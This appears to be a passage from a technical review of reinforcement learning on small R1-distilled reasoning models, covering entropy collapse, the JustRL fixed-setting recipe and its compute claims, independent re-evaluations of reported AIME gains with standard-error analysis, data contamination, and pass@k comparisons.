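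Other studies also find no fixed relation between entropy and accuracy. Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives on 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, and the accuracy ranking did not match the entropy ranking. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. Its 3B and 7B models still scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH-500, although the best 7B model reached 77.2%. These experiments were small, with one run per objective and updates to only a small set of added weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes low-entropy runs in which the model was becoming more certain of good answers, and a run whose entropy stayed high while accuracy swung back and forth.

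Better accuracy can itself lower entropy, and a decline of that sort is no reason for concern. Yu and colleagues found that failed rollouts had higher entropy than successful ones in all 12 of the trained models they compared. If successful rollouts average 0.2 nats and failed ones 0.4, raising the success rate from 40% to 80% lowers overall entropy from 0.32 to 0.24 nats, even though neither kind of rollout has become more predictable.

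Another line of work treats entropy as something the model spends to gain reward. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites an empirical formula from Cui and colleagues:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Performance rises as entropy falls and can go no higher than b − a, which it reaches when entropy is zero. If the constants were the same for every method, preventing collapse would only delay the same final result. Skywork's slower runs finished higher, so changing the method must have changed the curve. Jin and colleagues' adaptive run also kept improving on AIME 2024 while entropy fluctuated around its starting value, which the formula doesn't allow for.

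The experiments justify preventing entropy collapse in the first few hundred steps of training models distilled from R1, but not treating higher entropy as a goal. The simplest way to prevent the collapse is to make one update per batch. A cleaner test would train the same distilled model several times at each of several target entropies and change nothing else.

Entropy also affects how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Jin and colleagues trained a model using GRPO with fixed entropy bonuses of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where the negative value pushes entropy down. Training made the model more confident in both its correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. The effect was strongest with the negative bonus and weakened as the bonus increased. A model with collapsed entropy may score as well as another on a benchmark, but its confidence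 may be a poorer guide to which answers to trust.

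## Training in one stage with fixed settings

Most of the projects above raised the response-length limit, filtered the problems again or replaced the reference model during training, and it is unclear which of these measures a small distilled model needs. At Tsinghua University, He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, left nearly all of them out. They fixed the remaining settings and let each run go on for about two weeks without intervening. (This He is not the first author of Skywork's report.)

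### The recipe

The group used identical settings to train two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. One was DeepSeek's student model. The other was OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, which NVIDIA had fine-tuned on written mathematical solutions and which starts out much stronger on competition problems.

| Setting | Value in both runs |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO, as implemented in the open training software veRL |
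| Reward | right or wrong, from DAPO's rule-based checker |
| Problems | DAPO-Math-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems, unfiltered |
| Response-length limit | 15K tokens, plus 1K for the prompt |
| Batch | 256 problems with 8 rollouts each |
| Problems per update | 64, so four updates per batch |
| Clipping | ratio kept between 0.8 and 1.28 |
| KL penalty and entropy bonus | none |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 |
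| Learning rate | 0.000001, constant |
| Hardware | 32 A800 chips for about 15 days |

He, Qu and colleagues list nine kinds of technique that other groups had used on models of this size. POLARIS used seven of them, and ProRL-V2, a continuation of NVIDIA's long run on the 1.5B student, used six. Their own method, JustRL, uses one, the raised upper clipping bound known as clip-higher.

JustRL is simple to run, but earlier projects had already done some of the experiments needed to find its settings. Its clipping bound, checker and problems came from DAPO, and several groups had already dropped the KL penalty.

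The recipe also controls response length without a separate length penalty, because truncated rollouts usually score as wrong. The DeepSeek student's average response fell from 7,000 to 8,000 tokens at the start to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000, without a first stage that used a shorter length limit. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested the trained model on physics problems with the same 15K-token limit and found that between half and two-thirds of its gain came from finishing more often.

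### The two runs

During training, the DeepSeek student's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28% to 58% over about 4,000 steps, and OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B passed 70% after about 3,000. Scores were somewhat lower in the final evaluation, which allowed 32K tokens and averaged accuracy over 32 responses per problem on AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average over nine mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
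| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | 29.9 | 22.4 | 37.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 40.2 | 28.7 | 44.9 |
| ProRL-V2 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 53.1 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 52.6 | 38.8 | 54.9 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 58.8 | 48.4 | 56.7 |
| QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B | 71.6 | 62.1 | 63.8 |
| JustRL-Nemotron-1.5B | 69.7 | 62.9 | 64.3 |

The gap between 58% and 52.6% is too wide for sampling error on a single checkpoint, though a curve with many checkpoints will always have some peaks that are due to chance. The lower figure is safer. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the released model at 51.3% on AIME 2024 and 37.5% on AIME 2025, against 28.5% and 24.0% for the student, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. Their group shares a member with JustRL's, so this isn't a fully independent check, but it puts the AIME 2024 gain at about 23 points, as in the table, rather than 30.

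JustRL's lead over the elaborate recipes is small. It beats ProRL-V2 by 0.7 points on AIME 2024, which is well within sampling error. On average, it leads ProRL-V2 by 1.8 points and QuestA by 0.5. QuestA, which starts from the same Nemotron model, includes part of a worked solution in each training prompt as a hint and later shortens it. Since there was only one run per recipe, the results are best read as JustRL matching both.

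Training was also steady. The checker gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the rise in mean reward from about −0.6 to +0.4 means accuracy on the training problems rose from roughly 20% to 70%. Late in the run, entropy moved between 1.0 and 1.6 nats, several times the level that Skywork and NVIDIA aimed for. JustRL's settings worked on two models but may need retuning elsewhere, because the same upper clipping bound had not helped Skywork's 7B run with four updates per batch.

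### Checking the claim of half the compute

He, Qu and colleagues conclude that JustRL needed half the compute of its rivals. They estimate a token budget for each run:

$$\text{budget}=\text{steps}\times\text{problems per batch}\times\text{rollouts per problem}\times\text{maximum length}$$

They then double the figure for any recipe with dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rollouts all got the same reward and generates new ones until the batch is full. Some correction is right in principle, because the batch size counts only the groups that are kept. The factor of two assumes that half of all groups are discarded.

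| Run | Rollouts in training batches | Published budget (tokens) | Budget without doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek | 9 million | 140 billion | 140 billion |
| ProRL-V2, including the earlier run | at least 14 million | 280 billion | 140 billion |
| JustRL-Nemotron | 7 million | 110 billion | 110 billion |
| QuestA | 4 million | 260 billion | 130 billion |

Without the doubling, the advantage over ProRL-V2 disappears and the advantage over QuestA nearly disappears. The assumed rate is plausible for a right-or-wrong reward. In a later run on a 2B model with 8 rollouts per problem, the MiniCPM RL Team found that 55% to 70% of groups had identical rewards. ProRL probably discards fewer groups because it generates at least 16 rollouts per problem and gives partial credit on some tasks, both of which make identical rewards less likely.

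The formula also counts every rollout at the maximum length. JustRL's responses mostly used less than a third of their limit, so its real output was nearer 40 billion tokens than 140 billion. ProRL trained mostly with an 8K limit, so the formula can't have overestimated its output by as much per rollout. This error overstates JustRL's token use relative to ProRL's. Another error understates it relative to QuestA's, because the QuestA budget assumes a 32K limit, while Yang lists its training limit as 24K. At 24K and without doubling, the estimate for QuestA is about 98 billion tokens, less than JustRL's 140 billion.

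GPU hours can be compared without these assumptions. JustRL trained for fifteen days on 32 A800s, or about 11,500 GPU hours. NVIDIA reported about 16,000 for the first version of its 1.5B model alone, on H100s, which are faster. JustRL therefore used less compute than ProRL-V2, quite possibly less than half as much.

Less than a third of NVIDIA's training problems were mathematical, whereas all nine benchmarks in the JustRL comparison are. JustRL trained only on mathematics and matched NVIDIA's model there with less compute. This doesn't show that NVIDIA's schedule was wasteful, because NVIDIA's run also covered other subjects. To show that, someone would have to train a model with the fixed recipe on NVIDIA's data mixture, or with NVIDIA's schedule on DAPO's problems.

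JustRL takes a lot of compute. It used about three times as many GPU hours as DeepScaleR, and its average score was 10 points higher. The paper lists DeepScaleR's budget as 2.2 billion tokens, but its own formula gives about 22 billion, so the listed figure seems to be too low by a factor of ten.

### Putting two common additions back

The group also ran two ablations on the DeepSeek student, each for more than 3,000 steps. The first added DAPO's overlong penalty, which lowers the reward for responses that reach the last 4,000 tokens before the length limit. The second kept that penalty and replaced the checker with DeepScaleR's, which accepts more correct answers.

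| Version | AIME 2024 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 55% | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| With overlong penalty | levels off at 50% | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| With overlong penalty and more lenient checker | levels off at 45% | 0.5 to 0.6 |

He, Qu and colleagues think the penalty pushed the model towards short answers before it had explored enough. The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. By step 1,000, the unpenalised model had already shortened its responses to 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, far below the range where the penalty applies, but the accuracy curves separated only after about step 2,000. The penalty may still have mattered on the hardest problems, where responses are longest.

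The penalised versions had lost much of their variety but had not collapsed in the sense used earlier. An entropy of 0.5 or 0.6 is low for this run but about twice the level Liu and colleagues recommended for their 7B model, which trained well at that lower level.

The second ablation is more surprising, because a checker that marks fewer right answers wrong should help. JustRL's own checker compares strings and doesn't use algebra software to recognise equivalent answers, according to the project's code page (THUNLP, *JustRL*, 2025). He, Qu and colleagues suggest that a strict checker gives fewer groups perfect scores, which leaves more groups that GRPO can learn from. That is possible, but some of what the model learned from those extra groups would be formatting rather than mathematics. They also suggest that requiring an exact format makes the model reason more carefully. They tested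 neither idea, and they never tried the lenient checker without the penalty. AceReason-Nemotron made large gains with a symbolic checker, so lenient checking can't always be harmful.

Each version had a single run. He (2026), in *JustRL*, a talk on the project, said each ablation took two weeks on 32 GPUs, and few groups would have enough compute for repeats. The late separation matters for other experiments too, because anyone who had compared these versions for 1,000 steps would have found no difference. At He's figure of about five minutes per step, 2,000 steps take more than 5,000 GPU hours, which is more than all of DeepScaleR's training took.

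The two runs show that, given enough compute, a 1.5B model can reach this level of accuracy in mathematics without staged limits, resets or repeated filtering. The ablations show that two additions did harm in one setup. They did not test the other techniques on the list, any of which might improve JustRL.

### Larger models and smaller budgets

Nobody has published a direct comparison of JustRL with a staged recipe at 7B or above. Skywork's experiments come closest, since its 7B run with a simpler configuration matched the released model. That run used filtered problems and one update per batch, so it supports simpler training in general more than JustRL's particular settings.

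Feng and colleagues trained both the 1.5B and the 7B student on DAPO's problems. For 1,500 steps, the smaller took about 160 hours on 32 A100s and the larger about 320. They then looked for a way to avoid the larger bill. For each token, their method compares the probabilities given by a small model after and before reinforcement learning, and rewards the larger model for choosing tokens that became likelier:

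$$r(v)=\log\pi_{\text{after}}(v)-\log\pi_{\text{before}}(v)$$

With JustRL as the "after" model, the transfer took about 4 hours on 8 A100s and raised the 7B student's score from 56.7% to 63.1% on AIME 2024 and from 40.5% to 48.8% on AIME 2025. When the researchers trained a small model themselves and transferred its gains, the 7B student did better than after the same number of steps of direct reinforcement learning. Training a small model can therefore help improve a larger one, but the transferred scores are still 5 to 6 points below those of AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which trained in stages. It is unknown whether direct training with fixed settings would close that gap.

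The evidence on off-policy training is also limited. JustRL made four updates per batch, so most of its updates were off-policy, but only slightly, since no rollout was more than three updates old. (He's talk gives the batch size as 64, apparently meaning problems per update. If 64 was the whole batch, training was on-policy and the token budget was a quarter of the published figure.) Asynchronous systems train on older rollouts, and the measures against entropy collapse may be worth using there.

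The case for staged limits is strongest when compute is limited, because a fixed 15K limit allows long, compute-heavy rollouts from the first step. He, Qu and colleagues expect that extra techniques may help when compute is very short. A fair test would compare both recipes after equal GPU hours, at several points during training.

### Minimal recipes in 2026

In 2026, OpenBMB adapted JustRL to train *MiniCPM5-1B*, a small general-purpose model, but added back some complexity. The model's page credits JustRL as the inspiration for its reasoning stage, which uses the same 17,000 problems but adds a two-stage length schedule. Reinforcement learning and a later round of distillation together raised average scores by about 16 points and cut the share of responses that ran out of tokens by about 29 points. Because OpenBMB reports only the combined effect of the two steps, these figures don't show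 whether the length schedule was worth adding.

In *JustRL II* (2026), the MiniCPM RL Team gave the recipe a harder test by applying it to MiniCPM5-2B, which already produced long reasoning. They raised the length limit to 128K tokens, merged three public datasets into about 100,000 problems and added dynamic sampling. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 61% to 74% in the first 150 steps but did not improve over the next 250. Meanwhile, the average response grew from about 30,000 tokens to 45,000–50,000, the share of responses cut off rose from about 1% to 6–8%, and more responses became repetitive.

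This is almost the reverse of what happened at 15K, where responses shortened on their own and accuracy kept rising. The tight limit in the original recipe may have had much the same effect as a length penalty. This is only a guess, because the two projects also differ in model and data.

The team's remedy was to add a second network, which GRPO omits, so that different tokens in one rollout can receive different credit. OpenBMB's *JustRL II base model*, the page for the starting checkpoint, also lists control of overlong responses and a cleaned set of 32,412 problems that excludes those the model already solved in all 8 attempts. The full recipe reached 81% by step 334. It is unclear how much of the extra 7 points came from the second network, because the team says in one place that the two runs used the same data and in another that the plain run used the original 100,000 problems.

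## Independent re-evaluation of the reported gains

Most of the scores given so far come from the groups that trained the models, each using its own prompts, sampling settings and software. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues at the universities of Tübingen and Cambridge tested many of the early models in a single setup and measured smaller gains than the developers had reported. They concluded that, among the models trained from R1's 1.5B student, only DeepScaleR improved robustly, but their figures provide nearly as strong evidence for another, FastCuRL.

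### How scores vary when the model stays the same

Hochlehnert and colleagues put the standard deviation between runs with different random seeds, which determine the tokens the sampler picks, at 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs, because a standard deviation that large is nearly impossible on AIME. If a model solves problem i with probability p_i and writes one response per problem, the standard deviation of its score is

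$$\frac{1}{30}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{30}p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The standard deviation is largest, at 9.1 points, when every p_i is 0.5. In the study's final results, it ranges from 3.3 to 7.7 points on the two AIME benchmarks for the 1.5B and 7B models distilled from R1 and the models trained from them.

Averaging k responses per problem divides this spread by √k. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that one small model scored 42.9%, 43.8% and 47.5% on AIME 2024 across three seeds, with 8 responses per problem. With 32 responses, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points between seeds, about what the formula predicts.

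Extra runs don't correct for test settings that change the average accuracy. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' experiments, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens with a combined probability of p, moved it by up to 8 points. The team therefore tuned both settings for each model before comparing the models.

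When the team ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for R1's 7B student. The effect of hardware is probably much smaller than 8 points, because with ten runs per cluster, the highest and lowest of five averages would typically differ by 4 or 5 points through chance alone. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can reverse the choice between two nearly tied tokens and change the rest of the response, much as a new seed would.

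The team also compared two evaluation programs, LightEval and Evalchemy, using three runs in each. The 1.5B model distilled from R1 scored 26.6% in both, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. Lower output limits reduced accuracy by cutting off responses, as they did during DeepScaleR's training.

How a program extracts answers can have a far larger effect. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026) tested R1's students on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. Under exact matching, the 14B student scored 48.9%, but the 7B scored only 6.7%, which is below chance. Presumably the 7B often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

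### Results for models trained from the 1.5B student

For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues used rented machines with one A100 chip each and allowed these models up to 32,768 tokens per response. They ran each model ten times on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 40-problem AMC 2023, and three times on larger benchmarks.

Besides DeepScaleR, the re-evaluation covered several less elaborate or less well-known projects. FastCuRL trains in five stages that alternately shorten and lengthen the model's reasoning. STILL-3 came out of early experiments with training settings and resets of the reference model. II-Thought comes from the group Intelligent Internet, and Dang and Ngo released three models under the name Open-RS.

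The table gives the study's averages, with the standard deviation of single runs after the ± sign. The gains over the student and their standard errors follow from those figures.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain (standard error) | AIME 2025 | Gain (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5B student | 28.7 ± 4.8 | – | 22.3 ± 5.2 | – |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 (2.6) | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 8.0 (2.1) |
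| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 7.6 (2.0) | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 4.7 (2.0) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 6.0 (2.3) | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 1.7 (2.6) |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 3.3 (2.4) | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 1.7 (2.1) |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 2.6 (2.9) | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 0.4 (2.4) |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 1.0 (2.1) | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 2.4 (2.6) |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 0.2 (2.4) | 21.3 ± 4.2 | −1.0 (2.1) |

It is easy to misread the ± figures as the uncertainty of the averages. An average of ten runs is much steadier than one run, and its standard error is the standard deviation divided by √10, or about 3.2. For AIME 2024 that gives 1.5 points for the student and 2.1 for DeepScaleR. The standard error of the gain is

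$$\sqrt{1.5^2+2.1^2}\approx 2.6$$

so DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is 3.2 standard errors. The opening figure of *A Sober Look* instead compares the trained models' averages with the spread of the student's single runs, and its caption concludes that the improvements fall within the student's normal variation. That comparison would be appropriate for a model tested only once.

FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2024 is 3.7 standard errors, so it is even less likely than DeepScaleR's to come from sampling luck. On AIME 2025, its gain is 2.3 standard errors. Hochlehnert and colleagues say that FastCuRL's AIME 2024 improvement did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, which they treat as a sign of overfitting. But DeepScaleR leads FastCuRL on AIME 2025 by only 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.8. In the study's separate table of pass@k results, DeepScaleR's single-response gain on that exam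 is 4.4 points, slightly less than FastCuRL's 4.7.

The other benchmarks give no reason to single out DeepScaleR either.

| Model | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | +4.7 (1.9) | +2.9 (0.6) | +0.5 (1.0) | +3.1 (0.7) |
| FastCuRL | +7.3 (1.8) | +3.0 (0.7) | +0.3 (1.0) | +4.1 (0.4) |
| II-Thought | +8.0 (2.0) | +1.7 (0.4) | +1.2 (0.7) | +2.5 (0.3) |
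| STILL-3 | +1.0 (2.1) | +1.7 (1.1) | −0.5 (0.7) | +1.5 (0.9) |

FastCuRL gained more than DeepScaleR on AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench and about the same on MATH-500. Neither clearly improved on Minerva Math. The standard errors for OlympiadBench, MATH-500 and Minerva Math are rough because they come from only three runs, but the OlympiadBench gains are large compared with them. II-Thought also improved on several benchmarks, though not clearly on AIME.

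STILL-3's 6.0-point gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors, which would be fairly convincing for a single model chosen in advance. But the AIME table includes seven trained models, and the chance that at least one would show such a gain by luck is perhaps one in ten. STILL-3's results on the other benchmarks don't settle whether the gain is real.

Open-RS is the clearest case of a reported gain that could not be reproduced. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that its developers reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. In the re-evaluation, none of the three models gained more than 2.6 points on either AIME benchmark. With standard errors below 3 points, the tests could have missed a small gain but not one of 10 points.

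In the re-evaluation, even DeepScaleR gained only 8.3 points on AIME 2024, compared with the 14.3 its developers reported. This may be partly because the re-evaluation tuned the sampling settings for the starting model too, which makes it harder to beat.

*A Sober Look* lists the 7B Light-R1 model as trained with reinforcement learning, but this appears to be a mistake. Hariri and colleagues explain that the Light-R1 team made its 7B model by supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 hard problems and used reinforcement learning only for the 14B model. The 7B model scored 53.0% on AIME 2024 and 41.0% on AIME 2025, against 52.3% and 39.0% for R1's 7B student. The gains of 0.7 and 2.0 points are both smaller than their standard errors of 2.5 and 2.2, but given how the model was trained, this is not evidence against reinforcement learning. Without Light-R1, *A Sober Look* seems to include no reinforcement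 learning run on any R1 student larger than 1.5B.

### The uncertainty from having only 30 problems

Averaging more responses per problem does not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 30 problems. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore treats problems, rather than responses, as the unit for significance tests.

The two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. With k responses per problem, the variance of a score across different sets of 30 similar problems is

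$$\frac{1}{30}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{k}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as k grows. R1's 1.5B student averages 28.7% on AIME 2024, and its single runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points. From these figures, the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) is about 0.07 and the variance of p_i is about 0.14. Even with unlimited responses per problem, the student's score would vary between sets of 30 problems with a standard deviation of about 6.7 points.

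The gain is more certain than either model's score because both models face the same problems, so an easy set raises both scores. The remaining uncertainty from the choice of problems depends on how evenly the improvement is spread. If DeepScaleR improved by 8.3 points on every problem, the choice of problems would add no uncertainty. If it instead became 50 percentage points more likely to solve five of the problems and stayed the same on the other 25, the average gain would still be 8.3 points, but the choice of problems would add a standard error of about 3.4. Combined with the standard error of 2.6 from sampling, the total would be 4.3, and the gain would be just under two standard errors.

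AIME 2025 helps because it adds 30 new problems. DeepScaleR's average gain over both exams is about 8.2 points. If the gains on each exam came from a few problems, as in this example, the combined standard error would be about 2.9 points. The evidence of improvement would still be good, but weaker than if sampling error were the only uncertainty. The study's averages don't show how DeepScaleR's gain was distributed across problems, so the true standard error may be smaller.

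To measure this uncertainty directly, Hariri and colleagues took 80 responses from each of 20 model configurations on 120 problems. They then repeatedly drew 120 problems at random from that set, allowing repeats, and recalculated each score. The best model scored 75.6%, with a 95% interval from 68.8% to 82.2%. With only 30 problems, the interval would be about twice as wide. In a separate test on 186 problems, four full runs of one model differed by less than 1 point, so collecting more responses at that stage would do little to make the score more precise.

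This makes models with similar scores hard to rank. If the difference between two models varied from problem to problem as much as in the DeepScaleR example, a 2-point lead would need about 350 problems to reach two standard errors, or nearly 12 years of AIME problems.

### The later models and their larger samples

*A Sober Look* concludes that most reinforcement learning brings no meaningful gain to models distilled from R1. This conclusion applies only to a handful of early 1.5B models, because the paper did not test Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, Skywork-OR1, AceReason-Nemotron or JustRL.

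Skywork-OR1, JustRL and AceReason-Nemotron average over 32 or 64 responses per AIME problem, which reduces the sampling error on a gain to between 1 and 2 points and largely removes the problem of random seeds. The gains also exceed the uncertainty from having few problems. AceReason-Nemotron-14B gained 17.2 points on AIME 2025. Even if that came from a 50-point improvement on about ten of the 30 problems and none on the rest, the gain would be nearly four standard errors above zero.

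Averaging more responses can't correct for a starting score that another group measured under different settings, or for choosing the best of many saved checkpoints. It also doesn't show whether the same recipe would work again, since all the responses come from one trained model. Scores from three training runs of the method in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, but that method is different, and long reinforcement learning runs may be less consistent.

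All of the R1 students discussed here also started as Qwen models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that even random rewards can raise Qwen models' scores, an effect that other researchers did not see with Llama or OLMo. Training an R1 student with random rewards would show how much of its gain comes from this effect.

### Overlap between training data and test problems

A model might also score well because it has seen the test problems or their answers. AIME problems appear online soon after the exam, so they could enter the data for pretraining, distillation or reinforcement learning. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) shows that this is common for older exams. The project pooled 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 into a larger benchmark, then removed 53 that overlapped with training problems from DAPO, the collection JustRL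 used, and two that overlapped with its validation set.

| AIME year | Problems before the check | Problems kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 2 |
| 2023 | 30 | 4 |
| 2024 | 30 | 30 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 |
| 2026, first exam only | 15 | 14 |

By this check, JustRL's reinforcement learning data contained no problems from AIME 2024 or 2025. Chen and colleagues similarly removed from AceReason-Nemotron's training data any mathematics problem that shared nine consecutive words with a common benchmark. But neither check covers Qwen's pretraining data, which may include problems from AIME 2024.

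AIME 2025 is a safer test than AIME 2024 because it came out too late to be used in pretraining or distillation. Developers also used AIME 2024 more often to monitor training and decide when to change settings, which can favour a model even if it never trains on the problems. Memorised problems don't necessarily inflate a gain, since the starting model has memorised them too, but they could if reinforcement learning makes the model better at using what it has memorised.

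Hochlehnert and colleagues argue that models trained with reinforcement learning overfit, because they score lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. But the 1.5B model distilled from R1 also scores 6.4 points lower on AIME 2025, without any reinforcement learning. Only a larger drop would suggest that reinforcement learning caused overfitting.

| Model | Drop from AIME 2024 to 2025 | Beyond the student's drop | Standard error |
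|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5B student | 6.4 | – | – |
| DeepScaleR | 6.7 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| FastCuRL | 9.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| STILL-3 | 10.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

None of the extra drops is much larger than its standard error. Two models in the study that had only supervised fine-tuning, OpenR1 and OpenThinker2, dropped by 12.8 and 12.0 points.

AIME 2025 may simply be harder. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, OLMo-3-7B-Think averaged 70.1% on AIME 2024, 65.6% on AIME 2025 and 71.1% on AIME 2026, which took place after the model's release. The larger R1 students show even less sign of overfitting to AIME 2024. AceReason-Nemotron gained more on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 at both 7B and 14B, and so did Skywork's 7B and 32B models.

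### Scores on newer contests

The most useful re-evaluation of the later 1.5B models comes from He, Qu and colleagues, who tested DeepScaleR and ProRL-V2 under the same settings as their own competing model, JustRL. Besides AIME, they included 2025 contests from Harvard and MIT (HMMT), Brown University (BRUMO) and Carnegie Mellon University (CMIMC).

| Model | HMMT 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | CMIMC 2025 |
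|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5B student | 13.4 | 30.9 | 12.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 19.0 | 40.0 | 21.0 |
| ProRL-V2 | 19.4 | 47.3 | 25.9 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 22.0 | 52.7 | 25.6 |

DeepScaleR gained 7.6 points on average over the three contests, close to the 8 that Hochlehnert and colleagues found on AIME. Two outside groups therefore agree that the gain is real but smaller than its developers reported. ProRL-V2 gained 11.8 points on average over the same contests, with gains of 22.0 on AIME 2024 and 13.3 on AIME 2025. He, Qu and colleagues had no incentive to overstate a competing model's results, so this is good evidence that longer training brought larger gains than any reported in *A Sober Look*. JustRL's developers measured its average gain of 14.4 points themselves, although a partly overlapping group later measured similar AIME scores.

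There is less independent evidence for the larger models. Hariri and colleagues tested models on 120 problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BRUMO 2025. AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B averaged 60.7%, and Light-R1's 14B model averaged 58.3%. These scores confirm that both models are strong, but Hariri and colleagues did not test either one's starting model, so the scores can't show how much reinforcement learning added.

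Researchers have also begun testing on AIME 2026. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) trains R1's 32B distilled model with GRPO and, separately, with a new variant called ConSPO, then averages scores over 32 responses per problem.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.7 | 43.1 | 49.6 | 26.0 |
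| ConSPO | 65.0 | 46.3 | 52.5 | 27.6 |

ConSPO leads on all four contests, but on AIME 2024 both versions score well below the 72.6% that DeepSeek reported for the same distilled model before any reinforcement learning. Either the training made the model worse or the test settings were less favourable. Determining which would require testing the model as it was before reinforcement learning, under those same settings.

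## Whether reinforcement learning makes new problems solvable

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average accuracy by making it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, or by enabling it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Researchers try to distinguish the two by giving each model many attempts per problem. Results for models distilled from R1 are mixed. NVIDIA's 7B model solves programming problems that its starting model fails to solve in 1,024 attempts, but on AIME much of the advantage from reinforcement learning disappears as the number of attempts grows.

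### Pass@k and its estimator

If each response to a problem is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a pass@64 of about 96%. Raising its success rate to 50% adds 45 points to pass@1 but less than 4 to pass@64. For a very hard problem, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 5% adds about 5 points to pass@1 and 90 to pass@64. At large k, pass@k therefore depends almost entirely on problems that the model rarely or never solves.

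Evaluators don't know p, so they sample n responses, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The standard estimate for one problem is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k responses that contain no correct response. With 4 responses, 1 of them correct, 3 of the 6 possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 0.5. Putting c/n into the first formula instead would give 0.44, and such estimates are too low on average. When n equals k, the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1, so a pass@k curve is usually noisiest at its right-hand end.

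### The case that training only sharpens existing abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva Math, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

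From this, Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes correct solutions more likely but adds no new ones and loses some. They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found them typical of the base model's own output. That test covered only two AIME problems.

Most of these experiments started from base models or ordinary instruction-tuned ones, but two results concern models distilled from R1. In the first, the 7B distilled model scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k, which Yue and colleagues take as evidence that distillation can add solutions the base model lacks. Part of this lead may come from longer attempts, since the base model supports only 4,096 tokens, according to Liu and colleagues, and the distilled model often writes more than twice that.

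Only in the second result did reinforcement learning start from a distilled model. Yue and colleagues compared DeepCoder-14B with the 14B model distilled from R1 on LiveCodeBench v5. They report the same pattern as elsewhere, but show it only as a curve, without exact numbers. They suggest that distillation before reinforcement learning may help for a time, because it gives the model better solutions to choose from.

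### Opposing evidence from the distilled models

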